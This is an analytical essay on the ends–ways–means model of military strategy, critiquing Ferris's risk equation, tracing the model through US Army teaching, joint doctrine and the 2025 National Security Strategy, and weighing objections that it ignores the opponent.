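Θ = |E − M| + |E − W| + |W − M|

E, W and M stand for ends, ways and means. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. Ferris lists his assumptions in an endnote: the risks add together, they have equal weight, a surplus counts as much as a shortage, and any interaction between the risks is secondary. He takes the first two from Lykke's definition of strategy as a sum.

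He does not test the equation with numbers. The following test is not his and needs only a few invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Case | E, W, M | Aspirational | Design | Menu | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious way, too few means | 10, 10, 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| More modest way | 10, 7, 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Way cut to fit the means | 10, 4, 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Small end, large means | 4, 4, 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
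| All three match | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Θ adds the gaps between all three pairs of numbers. The gap from the lowest to the middle number and the gap from the middle to the highest add up to the gap from the lowest to the highest, so Θ always equals twice that full gap, wherever the middle number lies. This is why the first three rows give the same total.

This is a serious fault in a tool for planners. A staff officer usually receives the objective from above and has limited influence over the budget, so the main choice left is the way. If the objective is 10 and the means are 4, every way from 4 to 10 gives a total risk of 12, and the total doesn't help the officer choose among them. Only the separate columns change, as the risk moves from menu to design, so Ferris's three named risks are more useful to a planner than his total.

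The same property undermines his assumption that interactions are secondary. One of the three risks is always the sum of the other two, so the equation counts the same gap twice. Changing the objective also normally changes both aspirational and design risk, since E appears in both.

The fourth row shows a problem with his symmetry assumption, because a small objective with lavish resources gets the same 12 as a large objective with poor ones. Ferris cites Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, where American forces had abundant means and modest aims. The equation would rate such an operation as no safer than a German invasion of the Soviet Union with an equal gap in the other direction. This contradicts his own grid, which shows no menu risk where means are plentiful and the way demands little. In the last row, matched scores give zero risk however poor the strategy is, as with the level stool.

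It is also unclear what the scores measure. Money works for means and fairly well for ways, since a planner can compare a budget with the cost of a method. But an objective has no cost until somebody chooses a way to reach it. The council could count children instead. If it wants 400 swimmers, its timetable has room for 300 children, and its budget pays for 200, the three scores share a unit and Θ is 400. That is twice the shortfall of 200 children, which the council could find by subtracting 200 from 400. If it found room for 500 children in the timetable without a larger budget, the shortfall would stay at 200 but Θ would rise to 600. Counting children also works only because the council assumes that lessons teach them to swim.

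Ferris may have meant the equation only as shorthand for the three pairs, and that use is harmless. An article in Military Strategy Magazine defends Lykke similarly, arguing that he offered the elements as questions to ask rather than variables in a formula. Asking whether the method suits the objective is more informative than scoring the difference between them.

### Four ways to restore balance

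A planner who finds a mismatch can change the ends, change the ways, add means or accept the risk. Ferris illustrates the first three with many historical cases but says little about the drawbacks of each remedy.

**Reduce, delay or phase the ends.** Ferris puts this first among the remedies for aspirational risk. In the Paris Peace Accords of 1973, the United States accepted a less comprehensive settlement with North Vietnam than it had originally wanted. This brought its objectives closer to what it was willing to spend, partly by giving up some of what the war was for. Two years later North Vietnam conquered the South.

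Delay can seem to give up less, because the objective remains in the plan. Ferris's example is Hitler's decision to postpone the invasion of Britain, which freed aircraft and troops for the Balkans and Russia but left Britain in the war. Ferris also cites the invasion of the Soviet Union as an example of over-reach, so one of his remedies freed forces for one of his worst cases. A planner who postpones an objective needs to check how the freed resources will be used.

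Phasing means taking objectives in order of priority, as American forces did when they crossed the Pacific island by island. Ferris cites the Cold War as an example of spreading an objective over a longer period so that it needs fewer resources at any one time. Both methods reduce the resources needed in a given year, but the total may grow, and an enemy to be confronted later gets time to prepare.

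Planners can restore balance by changing the ways. A government can replace a commander, create a new organisation, bring in diplomats and economists, or adopt a different method. In Afghanistan the United States involved allies partly to make the campaign look more legitimate, and allies who help usually get some say in how the coalition fights. Ferris also recommends checking progress at intervals, as the American moon programme did. These checks do not fix a bad method, but they help planners notice the problem sooner.

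His suggestion to do more of the same is more doubtful. He counts the firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945 as an intensified way that reduced design risk, without mentioning that it killed tens of thousands of civilians in Tokyo in a single night. Intensifying a method helps only when the method works and the planner has been using too little of it. Otherwise, it can make a mismatch worse. Ferris himself quotes the strategist Harry Summers, who thought that the United States went wrong in Vietnam by fighting guerrillas in the south when the source of the war was North Vietnam. If Summers was right, intensifying the fight against the guerrillas would have used more resources against the wrong target.

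**Planners can add or borrow means.** They can get resources from new allies, as in the Gulf War of 1991, or from other programmes and government borrowing, as in the Iraq war that began in 2003. A larger example is NSC-68, an American policy paper of April 1950. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, it called for a bigger military, more aid to allies and work on a hydrogen bomb to stop the spread of communism. The United States kept the objective and raised the means to fit it, which required a much larger defence budget.

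Ferris's extreme cases show how far a government may go when it refuses to reduce its ends. In the Second World War, Japan consumed its seed capital, the resources it needed to produce more. The German army on the Eastern Front lived off the land, and Ferris describes such a force as "self-sufficient". This increased the army's means on paper, but the food came from the people of the occupied territories, many of whom starved.

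Planners can also accept the risk, which Ferris allows for but doesn't list as a technique. He distinguishes a strategic "wobble", in which an imbalance disturbs a strategy without being fatal, from a strategic "collapse". He classes Britain's 1982 campaign to retake the Falkland Islands as over-reach, yet Britain won, though 255 of its servicemen died. Accepting the risk was sensible if the government thought the islands worth a real chance of defeat. Ferris introduces the two terms to help planners judge what risk is acceptable, but he gives no way to tell beforehand how much wobble a strategy can stand.

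### Spare means and mission creep

Most of these remedies address shortfalls. Ferris also considers the opposite case, in which means exceed ends and the planner achieves less than the resources would allow. He warns that ends also tend to grow until they use up the available means, which he calls mission creep when it happens without careful planning.

The council could meet this problem if a donor doubled its swimming budget. It might add diving, then a competitive team, then a bigger pool for the team. Each addition would be reasonable on its own, and none would have much to do with drownings. In a war, the additions can also bring in new enemies. Ferris cites the defence analyst Adam Siegel, who warned of lost focus, entanglement and the misuse of military assets. Siegel thought that "mission creep" covered several different changes:

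- In task accretion, a force takes on more tasks because the original objective turns out to need them.
- In mission shift, a force on the spot adopts new tasks that then enlarge the mission, while the political leaders have not decided to change it.
- In mission transition, the objectives themselves change without a clear statement.
- In mission leap, leaders openly choose new objectives and new tasks.

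Only some of these are failures of control. A government that openly enlarges its aims may be making a mistake, but it has made a decision and can match its means to the new aims.

The Korean War shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. Pasquarette (2025), in *Inchon's Real Story*, traces how American aims grew around General Douglas MacArthur's landing at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, on 15 September 1950. At the start of the war, the United States wanted only to stop North Korea's attack from succeeding. Six days before the landing, a National Security Council paper said that operations north of the 38th parallel, the old border, went beyond the mission, but also said that MacArthur would receive authority for them. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the paper a "masterpiece of obfuscation".

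The landing went better than most officials had expected, and two weeks later Secretary of Defense George Marshall told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north. On 6 November MacArthur approved the bombing of bridges over the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, without consulting Washington. China had entered the war, and the United States now faced a much larger enemy than the one it had just beaten.

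Pasquarette blames the absence of clear aims more than the victory. War aims had begun to grow during the summer, and President Truman had already said in a speech on 1 September that Koreans had a right to be free, independent and united. Pasquarette also thinks the administration could have avoided Chinese intervention by consolidating its gains south of the parallel and telling China that its objectives were limited. This only partly fits Ferris's explanation, because MacArthur had no idle troops waiting for a purpose. Instead, success made larger aims look achievable for about two months. A planner who scored the strategy in late September might have found the means more than sufficient for the original end, even as the danger was growing.

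Ferris thinks planners should avoid a surplus because ends tend to expand. Fixing the ends before the surplus appears is probably a better defence, because some spare capacity is also a reserve against bad luck. If one of the council's instructors falls ill, a third instructor who seemed unnecessary in September can fill in.

### Probability and consequence

Current American joint guidance on risk starts from possible harmful events. A planner estimates how probable each event is and how bad its consequences would be, then combines the two estimates, in the simplest version by multiplying them. If there is a one-in-five chance that an instructor will be ill for a term, and 60 children would then miss their lessons, the expected number of children missing lessons is 12. If there is a one-in-fifty chance that the pool's boiler will fail, and 300 children would then miss theirs, the expected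 number is 6. The council should probably arrange cover for the instructor before it buys a spare boiler.

The tilt of a stool shows neither how likely harm is nor how serious it would be. Two strategies can be equally unbalanced even if one risks a late swimming certificate and the other a nuclear war. The tilt also does not identify what might go wrong, whereas estimating a probability requires naming an event. This makes it hard to use imbalance to decide whether a risk is worth taking, as the British government had to in 1982.

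Risk as imbalance and risk as probability times consequence are complementary ideas. An imbalance can make a bad event more likely or more damaging. A council with only two instructors, for example, loses half its teaching when one is ill. A planner can therefore look for mismatches to find where a strategy is fragile, then use probability and consequence to decide which ones matter. The second step is often guesswork, since wars are few and differ from one another, and a figure of 20 per cent may be only an officer's opinion. Multiplying probability by consequence also hides the difference between a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster if both produce the same number.

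Defining risk by events also allows remedies other than adjusting ends, ways and means. *Thinking about defence and risk*, published on the Australian defence policy site The Strategist, observes that preventing a problem through diplomacy or foreign aid will often cost less than threatening or using force. A military planner who balances ends, ways and means takes the need for the strategy as given. Corporate risk managers raise a similar point about ends. An article in the trade publication StrategicRisk first asks whether an organisation's aspiration will still be relevant at the end of the planning period, then whether the strategy will achieve it and whether staff will carry out the strategy as planned. Ferris has no equivalent of the first question, since ways and means can perfectly match an objective that nobody needs any longer.

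### Risk to a strategy and risk from it

Ferris's three risks are all reasons a strategy might fail. A strategy can also create risks, some of which grow as it succeeds. Japan's advance south was meant to make the country secure, but it helped bring about the long war its leaders knew they could not win. Ferris classifies this as a case of ends exceeding means, but the way Japan chose had increased the means it needed. In Korea, success at Inchon led to an advance that brought China into the war. In both cases the danger came partly from another state's response, which the Lykke model has no term for.

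A plan can create risks even when there is no enemy, and those risks can fall on people who had no part in it, as they did on the civilians whose food kept the German army going. The council's swimming lessons could also create risks. Children who can swim 200 metres in a warm pool may visit the river more often, go in deeper and take along a younger brother who cannot swim. The ends, ways and means would match, and every child could pass the test at eleven, while drownings stayed the same or rose. To find out whether the lessons had this effect, the council would have to count how many children go into the river each summer as well as how many can swim.

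## 1982 to 2025: the model in US military teaching, doctrine and national strategy

Lykke first put the ends–ways–means model in print in 1982, in the reader he edited for the War College's strategy course. Later textbooks and doctrine used the same three terms. By 2010, when Ferris tried to turn the model into a measurement, American officers had been learning it for almost thirty years. In December 2025 the White House opened a National Security Strategy with a version of the three terms.

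### The course reader in 1982 and 1989

*Military Strategy: Theory and Application* was the main text for the strategy course at Carlisle. Lykke edited five editions in the 1980s, each more than 400 pages long, and he recalled that the commandant signed them as a formality. The college also sent copies to other Army libraries, including those at West Point and Fort Leavenworth. Webb compared the 1982 and 1989 editions and concluded that the later one covered a narrower range and gave Lykke a larger place.

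| | 1982 edition | 1989 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening articles | Four by other writers, on how strategic thought developed | Lykke's own |
| Authors in the chapter on fundamentals | Seven Americans, two Britons, a Frenchman, a Swede and an Israeli | Americans and Britons only |
| Pieces by Lykke | Two | Three |
| Pages on nuclear strategy | 31 | Nearly 130 |

In 1982 Lykke published writers who disagreed with him. Maurice Matloff, a former chief historian of the Army, thought that military and national strategy could no longer be separated. Thomas Etzold, drawing on Clausewitz, told planners to fit their plans to war's uncertainty rather than expecting war to fit their plans. By 1989 Lykke had dropped both pieces. He had also replaced an essay by the Israeli scholar Yehoshafat Harkabi, on how Clausewitz and his rival Antoine-Henri Jomini used theory, with short summaries of the two men.

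Webb thinks Lykke used his position as editor to make his own model the standard one. The missing articles support this view, but other details fit it less well. Lykke moved his article to the front as early as the second edition, in 1983, and said a Marine on the faculty had suggested the move. Lykke's third piece in 1989 is two pages of sayings from Sun Tzu. Webb also writes that the share of the book on different kinds of war and strategy fell from over half to a quarter, but he seems to leave nuclear strategy out of the second figure. With it included, his own page counts give more than 40 per cent.

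Even in 1982, students probably encountered Lykke's view first. They were asked only to scan Matloff, and Lykke's articles were the first from the book to fill a two-hour seminar by themselves. Nobody recorded the seminars, so Webb has to assume that instructors taught what the syllabus listed. The main loss by 1989 was that students could no longer find several good reasons to doubt Lykke's article a few pages before it.

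### Why the Army of the 1980s accepted the model

The reader reached only some officers, and Webb thinks the wider Army took to the model because it suited the wars the Army expected. In January 1980 President Carter declared that the United States would use force if necessary to stop an outside power from gaining control of the Persian Gulf. Lykke used this goal as an example of an end that required an Army strategy. Defence against the Soviet army in central Europe was another. Ways such as forward defence were already familiar, and the means were growing, with military spending rising by about seven per cent a year from 1981 to 1986. A planner in 1985 could therefore identify ends, ways and means without much trouble.

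The Army had also turned away from politics after Vietnam. In August 1976 General William DePuy, who ran its training and doctrine, complained to a retired general that the war colleges were "still operating on the political military level". He promised proposals to turn Carlisle towards operational problems. Webb thinks this probably led to Lykke's assignment to rethink the strategy course. Lykke arrived that summer, which fits, but Webb cites no document linking the two. His evidence from the Army's main manuals of 1976, 1982 and 1986 is stronger, since they prepared officers for tank battles and neglected guerrilla war. He also suggests that officers who disagreed bitterly about Vietnam could all accept the model because it let them treat their disagreement as one about ways.

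In a speech in November 1984, Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, set six conditions for sending troops into combat. They included clearly defined objectives, forces large enough to achieve them, and continual reassessment of how well the two fit together. In Lykke's terms, he was promising to give the Army ends and means and keep them matched. Lykke reprinted the speech in the 1989 reader. Some officers doubted the promise. David Petraeus, later a famous general, called the conditions unrealistic in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, which he chose not to publish.

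This explains why the Army liked the model in 1985, but it does less to explain why the Army kept it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Webb attributes that to the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, which made American doctrine in general look right. He also partly blames the model for later failures, from Somalia to Afghanistan, to turn battlefield success into lasting results. This is a reasonable suspicion, but he does not trace any decision in those wars back to the model.

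### Yarger's three tests

In *Strategic Theory for the 21st Century*, a short book for students at the Army War College in Carlisle, Yarger (2006) treats ends, ways and means as the college's own model and recommends it as a method for "articulating" strategies. Yarger thinks that forming a strategy takes both art and science, and gives the model the more limited role of helping the strategist explain the result to others.

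Yarger's definition of strategy returns to Lykke's older labels: the calculation of objectives, concepts and resources, within acceptable bounds of risk. But he adds that the purpose is to produce better outcomes than chance or other people would otherwise bring about, a baseline that Lykke's model didn't include. Under Yarger's definition, the town council has to match its pool and timetable to its target and also expect fewer drownings with the lessons than without them.

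Yarger also holds every strategy to three criteria: suitability, feasibility and acceptability. Officers usually learn them as questions.

| Test | Question | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Would reaching the objective in this way bring about the result that policy wants? | Will fewer children drown if all of them can swim 200 metres? |
| Feasibility | Can the available resources carry out the chosen way? | Are two instructors and three mornings a week enough? |
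| Acceptability | Is the result worth its cost, and will those who matter put up with it? | Will parents accept fewer hours of reading and arithmetic? |

Feasibility is the old comparison of ways with means, which Ferris later called menu risk. The other two tests go beyond Lykke's stool. Suitability is whether the strategy would achieve its intended effect, the second test that Lykke never gave his students. Acceptability rules out a strategy whose parts match but which costs more than its object is worth. All three tests depend on a judgement that they cannot supply, so a council that wrongly believes its swimming lessons will prevent drownings will judge its strategy suitable.

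Several of Yarger's premises address points the other panellists made to the Senate in 1987. He wants strategists to study the whole situation before choosing anything, and he insists that nobody can develop a good strategy in isolation, which contradicts Lykke's habit of treating military strategy as a separate component. He holds that policy dominates strategy but must adapt to what proves possible. These cautions are not part of the model, however, and an officer in a hurry can fill in the three terms without considering them. Yarger saw this danger and warned in his preface that a theory of strategy is "neither a simple checklist nor a cookbook solution".

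He also used very few examples, because he feared that readers would dispute the example instead of the idea, or copy its lessons to a different case. This is sensible for a theorist but a drawback in teaching, since a student can finish the book's account of the tests without seeing a real strategy fail one.

### Doctrine without Lykke's name

FM 5-0, the Army's 2010 manual on planning and operations, kept Lykke's idea of balance, stating that all plans "seek a balance for combining ends, ways, and means against risk". The definition of planning in the 2017 joint manual, Joint Publication 5-0, kept the three terms and mentioned the associated risks, but not balance. A year later, in Joint Doctrine Note 1-18, the Joint Chiefs of Staff stated that all strategies follow "the same fundamental logic" of ends, ways and means. Webb reports that none of the three texts credits Lykke.

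Webb thinks the omission of Lykke's name matters because it also removed his explicit assumption that military strategy is a separate component of national strategy. Officers who learn the three words from a manual may adopt that separation without noticing it. The 2018 note does not support this concern. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that force is the wrong tool for most political difficulties and must work in concert with diplomatic, informational and economic instruments. They add that an officer who thinks politics has no place in strategy does not understand the fundamentals. So writers can use Lykke's words without adopting his assumption. In their 2019 note, the Joint Chiefs come closer to Lykke's view by limiting military strategy to the military instrument, though they still call for integrating it with the others.

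The 2018 note also surrounds the three terms with two more steps. The strategist should:

1. analyse the strategic situation, at home and abroad;
2. define the desired ends;
3. develop the means;
4. design the ways;
5. assess the risks and costs.

The first step requires the planner to state the problem briefly and judge what the other parties want. A planner who took it seriously would have to ask what kind of war he was in, a question Drew had found missing from Lykke's scheme.

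Means come before ways here, as they do in the National War College primer of the same year, whereas Lykke put ways before means. The order can change the result. A council trying to prevent drownings will think of swimming lessons if it starts from its pool, but it may think of a fence, and then look for the money, if it starts by listing ways to prevent them. Starting from the means keeps a plan realistic, but it also favours whatever the planner already has, so it steers an army towards using force.

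After the fifth step, the strategist may have to return to the second. If the risk or cost is too high, or the means or the will are lacking, the Joint Chiefs want the ends changed, limited or delayed, much as Ferris proposed. They say there is "no magic formula" for calculating risk. They judge a strategy above all by whether it achieves the political aim at an acceptable cost, which partly answers Webb's complaint that Lykke's model leaves out success. Their scheme for ranking interests is weaker. The strategist asks what the country would die for (vital interests), fight for (important ones) or only fund (peripheral ones). Soldiers also die fighting for important interests, so the line between the first two is hard to draw.

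The Joint Chiefs replaced this note after twenty months. The 2019 version includes risk in the "fundamental logic" of every strategy and defines military strategy as the creation, employment and articulation of the military instrument. The word "creation" makes building forces part of strategy, and the note has a chapter on the "institutional" strategies by which the services shape their future forces. Mezzell and Hutto (2021) compared the two notes and warned that the changes could sacrifice the link between means and ends to "organizational impulse". Lykke would have recognised this danger from the admirals' goal of 600 ships. In defence of the 2019 note, somebody has to decide which ships to build long before anyone knows the war they will fight in, and Lykke's model offers little guidance on that decision.

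The US military has also used the terms to organise actual strategies. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy Description 2018* (2018), that year's strategy took its ends from the Secretary of Defense's objectives and named five mission areas as its main ways.

The official definition of strategy still does not follow the model. Anthony Cowden, a consultant who writes on naval warfare, quoted the Defense Department's dictionary in RealClearWire's *On the 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025). The entry he quoted still had the "prudent idea" wording, which does not mention ways or risk. Yet he reports that students in joint military education learn a working definition in which strategy is the way means are employed to achieve ends, while considering risk.

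### The National Security Strategy of 2025

Every administration since Ronald Reagan's has published a National Security Strategy, and Lawfare reports that the second Trump administration released its own on 4 December 2025. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) opens by defining strategy as "a concrete, realistic plan that explains the essential connection between ends and means", beginning with an accurate assessment of what the country wants and what tools it has or can realistically create. The introduction criticizes earlier strategies as lists of wishes and ends with three questions: what the United States should want, what means it has, and how to connect the two. The remaining sections answer them in that order.

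Castleberry Hernandez (2026) writes in *Rethinking the 2025 White House National Security Strategy* that the 2025 strategy appears to be the first such document to open with an explicit explanation of ends, ways and means. Its definition of strategy names only ends and means, which is closer to Liddell Hart's two-part version. What Lykke would have called ways appears under the heading "The Strategy". Cowden objects that strategy is the whole and not just the link between ends and means, though he admits to nit-picking. Some theorists also use "strategy" for the ways alone. The document still follows the model's structure, covering ends, then means, then ways, the same order as the 2018 note.

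The document's contents follow the model less well. The section on ends has twelve paragraphs on what the country wants overall and five points on what it wants from the world. The first group includes the world's most powerful military, its most innovative economy, scientific and technological leadership, and unrivalled "soft power", meaning influence by attraction. The next section lists all four again as means that America already has. This is not quite a contradiction, because the definition allows for tools that the country has yet to create, and a government can reasonably want to keep what it has. But the overlap makes it harder to compare the ends with the means.

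Cowden found a similar confusion in the paragraph that calls for the missile defence system known as Golden Dome. He argued that safety from missile attack is the end, and Golden Dome is something that might help provide it. If the system itself is the end, the government can succeed by building it, even if it never stops a missile. He also thought that the list of priorities, which should have set out ways, read more like a list of desired results. He noted that the document never addresses risk, but judged that anyone who read it would get a good idea of what the administration intended.

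### The case for a common language

Cowden published his review four days after the release, and he needed only the model and a careful reading to find most of the faults just described. This is the best argument for the model. Yarger had claimed that the people who write, judge and carry out a strategy need a common frame of reference because they work in different organisations, and that a shared theory provides one. With the model, a staff officer can ask which of the strategy's ways each task supports. A budget official can look for programmes that support none of the ways, and for ways that no programme funds. Legislators need such a shortcut most, because few of them have time to study strategic theory. The Goldwater–Nichols Act requires the president to send them a national security strategy every year, although presidents since Reagan have seldom met that schedule.

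The terms "ends", "ways" and "means" are less of a common language than the model's defenders suggest. Cowden remembers a long discussion with an instructor about whether the military is a means or a way, and concluded that the answer often depends on one's viewpoint. Two officials can settle such a dispute quickly, though, if each says whose strategy he is describing.

A quick check of ends, ways and means also misses some faults. The White House asserts that strength is the best deterrent, and Cowden replied that strength deters nobody who doubts the will to use it. That objection comes from deterrence theory, and the check would not have produced it. The model is better at helping a reader see what to ask for next. The White House's section on means lists nine national assets, from the financial system to the courage of the American people, but gives no sum of money for any of them, so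 a senator who wants to know whether the country can afford the strategy will have to ask for the budget.

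## 2005 to 2019: the objection that the model leaves out the opponent

Ends, ways and means all describe only one side of a conflict. A senator can use the budget to work out whether the country can afford its strategy, but not how China, Iran or a guerrilla army might respond to it. After the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, several scholars came to suspect that it had planned its wars as if the enemy would not react.

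### Strachan on Iraq and Afghanistan

Hew Strachan, a historian of war at Oxford, argued in *The Lost Meaning of Strategy* (2005) that strategy in its older sense, the work between politics and tactics, had disappeared. The world wars had widened the word's meaning to include grand strategy, and nuclear deterrence then made strategy hard to tell from foreign policy. In the 1980s the American and British armed forces adopted the "operational level" of war in place of the older strategy, and at that level generals had no say in the purpose of their campaigns. Strachan thought this separation of operations from policy helped explain why the United States committed too few resources to reach its objectives in Iraq and Afghanistan.

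A shortage of resources is the most ordinary mismatch in the Lykke model, and some officers noticed it before the invasion of Iraq. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate in February 2003 that occupying the country would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The 2005 article alone therefore gives little reason to blame the model.

Strachan gave the opponent a larger place in his 2007 *Annual Defence Lecture* at Chatham House, a London research institute. He argued that a policy expresses what one government intends, whereas a war has at least two sides, whose exchanges change what each wants. He quoted the Iraqi exile Sami Ramadani, who listed the reasons George W. Bush and Tony Blair had given for the Iraq war as it went on: Saddam Hussein's weapons, then democracy, then al-Qaida, then preventing a civil war.

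Strachan also criticised Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military adviser when Weinberger announced his six conditions for using force. In 1992, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Powell set out his own version, with clear objectives fixed in advance, overwhelming force, a quick victory and a known way out. Strachan objected that the enemy would do more than anyone in Washington to prevent a quick victory. He thought the easy win over Iraq in 1991 had encouraged this neglect of the enemy. NATO armies had developed their methods of manoeuvre to hold off a Soviet army they expected to be stronger, but after 1991 planners assumed that no enemy could counter their superiority.

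Official writing from the following years supports the charge of internal planning. In *Strategy: How to Make it Work*, Robert Mihara (2012) examined an article by General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who described strategy as balancing ends against the available ways and means. Dempsey listed three decisions: to bring new capabilities into regular use, shift attention to the Asia-Pacific, and cooperate better inside and outside the Defense Department. Mihara judged that the leadership was improving existing institutions when it should have been deciding which ends to pursue and which to abandon first if money ran short. His own remedy, ranking national interests, is also a form of internal planning.

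None of this shows that the model itself was the cause. Strachan did not mention Lykke in the lecture, and he blamed institutions as much as ideas, since Bush had sidelined the Joint Chiefs and ignored the National Security Council. He was also a little unfair to the "surge" of 2007, which he described as simply a resolve to put more troops into Iraq. Commanders also changed how the troops operated, moving many out of large bases and into neighbourhoods. Violence fell sharply over the following year, partly because Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans turned against al-Qaida. That change had begun before the extra troops arrived, and no comparison of American ends, ways and means would have predicted it.

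In *Strategy in Theory; Strategy in Practice* (2019), Strachan also warned that governments forget that "the enemy has a vote". One of his examples is the British defence review of 1997–98, which won praise for being led by strategy. The review prepared British forces for short interventions by sea and air. After al-Qaida attacked the United States in 2001, Britain instead fought two long campaigns led by its army, and had to buy armoured vehicles and drones in a hurry.

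### Elkus on relational strategy

Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, made a more abstract argument than Strachan's historical one. Elkus (2014), in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End*, argues that strategy is relational, meaning its result depends on what both sides do. A strategist may match ends, ways and means disastrously badly and still survive because the opponent has matched them even worse. It follows that a strategist may also match them well and lose to an opponent who has done better. If so, examining how well one side has matched them cannot show that its strategy is good.

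The Falklands campaign, which Britain won despite what Ferris called over-reach, fits the first half of this argument. Argentina had kept some of its best mountain troops on the Chilean border, and several of its bombs hit British ships without exploding. With better fuses and a different deployment, Argentina might have defeated the same British plan.

Elkus shows that balance is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but it may still improve the odds. Good brakes make a driver safer, even though a driver with worn brakes may get home on an empty road. The argument undermines only the view that balance is the test of a strategy, which Lykke's drawing of the stool can lead students to take.

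Elkus also separates two uses of the model. Lykke taught it as a guide for making strategy, where it describes how people ought to reason, much as an economist's model may show what a rational buyer would choose. It is much weaker as a tool for analysing strategies, because the analyst already knows who won and has to decide what counted as an end, a way or a means. The analyst can nearly always find an imbalance on the losing side, and can easily say that a general had no strategy when he had one that failed. Elkus calls these explanations "just so" stories.

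Analysts can judge Pericles' strategy against Sparta, which Ferris used as his example of design risk, as either a failure or a success. An analyst who looks at Athens' final defeat in 404 BC will find a method that did not suit its objective. One who stops in 421 BC, when the first phase of the war ended in a peace that left Athens with most of its empire, can praise a patient strategy that Athens had the resources to support. The model does not help analysts choose between these accounts.

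Even as a guide, the model suits some problems better than others. Elkus borrows a scale from the military educator Christopher Paparone. Technical problems, such as moving a force across an ocean, are at one end, and planners can largely calculate them. Problems at the other end have causes so entangled that planners should settle for a "good enough" result and keep reconsidering how they have framed the question. An intelligent opponent tends to push a problem towards the entangled end, because he can change the facts that planners base their calculations on.

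### Milevski's two logics

*Western strategy's two logics* (Milevski, 2019) explains why the model leaves out the opponent by separating two ideas that the word "strategy" used to combine. Instrumentality is the use of something for a purpose, as a carpenter uses a saw. Adversariality is action against an opponent who responds. Milevski finds both in Clausewitz's definition of war as an act of violence to impose our will upon the enemy. He argues that violence lacking either one is something other than war, such as a massacre.

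Milevski also asks whether an account of strategy covers only decisions or also their execution, which he calls performance. He compares three modern accounts.

| Account of strategy | Purpose | Opponent | Decisions or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Included | Included | Decisions only |
| Operational art | Included in principle, often neglected in practice | Included | Performance |
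| Ends–ways–means | Included | Missing | Performance |

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, accounts for the opponent. The economist Thomas Schelling applied it to nuclear threats, which were made in the hope of never carrying them out. Milevski objects that game theory leaves out execution. An army can choose the right attack and carry it out badly, which can't happen to a poker player who decides to fold. Even a victory can bring such heavy losses that it no longer frightens the enemy.

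Operational art, the planning and conduct of campaigns, has the opposite weakness. Its practitioners watch the enemy closely but may neglect what the war is for. Before the invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks told a senior Pentagon official to keep Washington focused on policy and strategy and leave him "the hell alone to run the war".

Milevski writes that the Lykke model "says nothing about the adversarial logic of strategy". A planner who considers the purpose but not the opponent can pick a plausible tool without knowing whether it will work against resistance. Milevski is less convincing when he classifies the model as an account of performance, because he admits that a planner can fill in the ways with a label such as "Shock and Awe", which describes very little of what anyone will do.

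Definitions of strategy no longer included the opponent once later writers stopped treating battle as the means. A battle needs two sides, so Clausewitz's definition included the enemy without naming him, but a planner can list forces or money without thinking about anyone else. Lykke's definition leaves out the enemy, and Milevski points out that those of Liddell Hart, Wylie and the theorist Colin Gray do too. He contrasts them with the French general André Beaufre, who defined strategy as a dialectic of "two opposing wills using force to resolve their dispute".

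Gray's and Wylie's definitions prove little, because a one-sentence definition has to leave most things out and both writers discussed the enemy at length elsewhere in their books. But officers use the Lykke model as a procedure, so it matters whether following it would lead them to notice what an enemy is doing.

### A balanced plan and a reacting opponent

The swimming lessons example has no opponent, so it cannot test this objection. Suppose instead that an army has to feed a town at the end of a long road, and insurgents want the town to go hungry.

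| Element | The army's plan |
|---|---|
| Ends | 100 truckloads of food reach the town every day |
| Ways | Four convoys of 25 trucks, each with ten armoured escorts |
| Means | 100 trucks, 100 local drivers, 40 escort vehicles |

The three elements match exactly, and the plan also passes Yarger's tests of suitability, feasibility and acceptability. For three months the insurgents ambush the convoys, the escorts drive them off, and the food arrives. Then the insurgents stop the ambushes and begin visiting the drivers' homes at night to tell them to quit. A month later only 60 drivers report for work.

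On Lykke's stool, the means leg is now too short, and the planner can try Ferris's remedies. He can reduce the end to 60 truckloads, which levels the stool until the next month, when 40 drivers turn up. He can change the way by forming two large convoys with 20 escorts each, which would protect the trucks better from ambushes, but the ambushes have already stopped. He can add means by raising wages and hiring 40 new drivers, but the insurgents can visit their homes too. Or he can accept the risk and let the town go short of food.

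None of these steps shows him why the drivers left. The same shortage could have come from several causes, each with a different cure.

| Why 40 drivers stay away | What the planner sees | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| An outbreak of flu | 60 drivers for 100 trucks | Two weeks' rest |
| Better pay at the port | 60 drivers for 100 trucks | Higher wages |
| Threats from the insurgents | 60 drivers for 100 trucks | Guards near their homes, or the arrest of those making the threats |

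The middle column is identical in every row because balancing compares the army's own ends, ways and means. A defender of the model could correctly call the problem design risk, since escorted convoys no longer suit the objective, but the planner can only reach this diagnosis after finding out what the insurgents are doing.

The escorts' success also contributed to the plan's failure, because losing every ambush gave the insurgents good reason to try something else. A commander who judged the plan by the number of ambushes would have thought it was working best in the month when it began to fail. Strachan described the insurgents' behaviour among peoples who resisted European armies in the nineteenth century. These peoples knew they would lose a direct fight against disciplined troops, so they avoided battle and relied on their local knowledge and links to the population.

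### Whether the opponent belongs under ways

Supporters of the model can reply that any sensible choice of ways already includes an assessment of the opponent. The army in the example sent armoured escorts with its food trucks because it expected attacks, and it chose ten per convoy because it had some idea of how large an ambush would be. Gray similarly defended the model's sparseness, arguing that leaving out the detail of particular cases keeps it simple and easy to grasp. On this view, the army chose its ways poorly, and its mistake does not show a flaw in the model.

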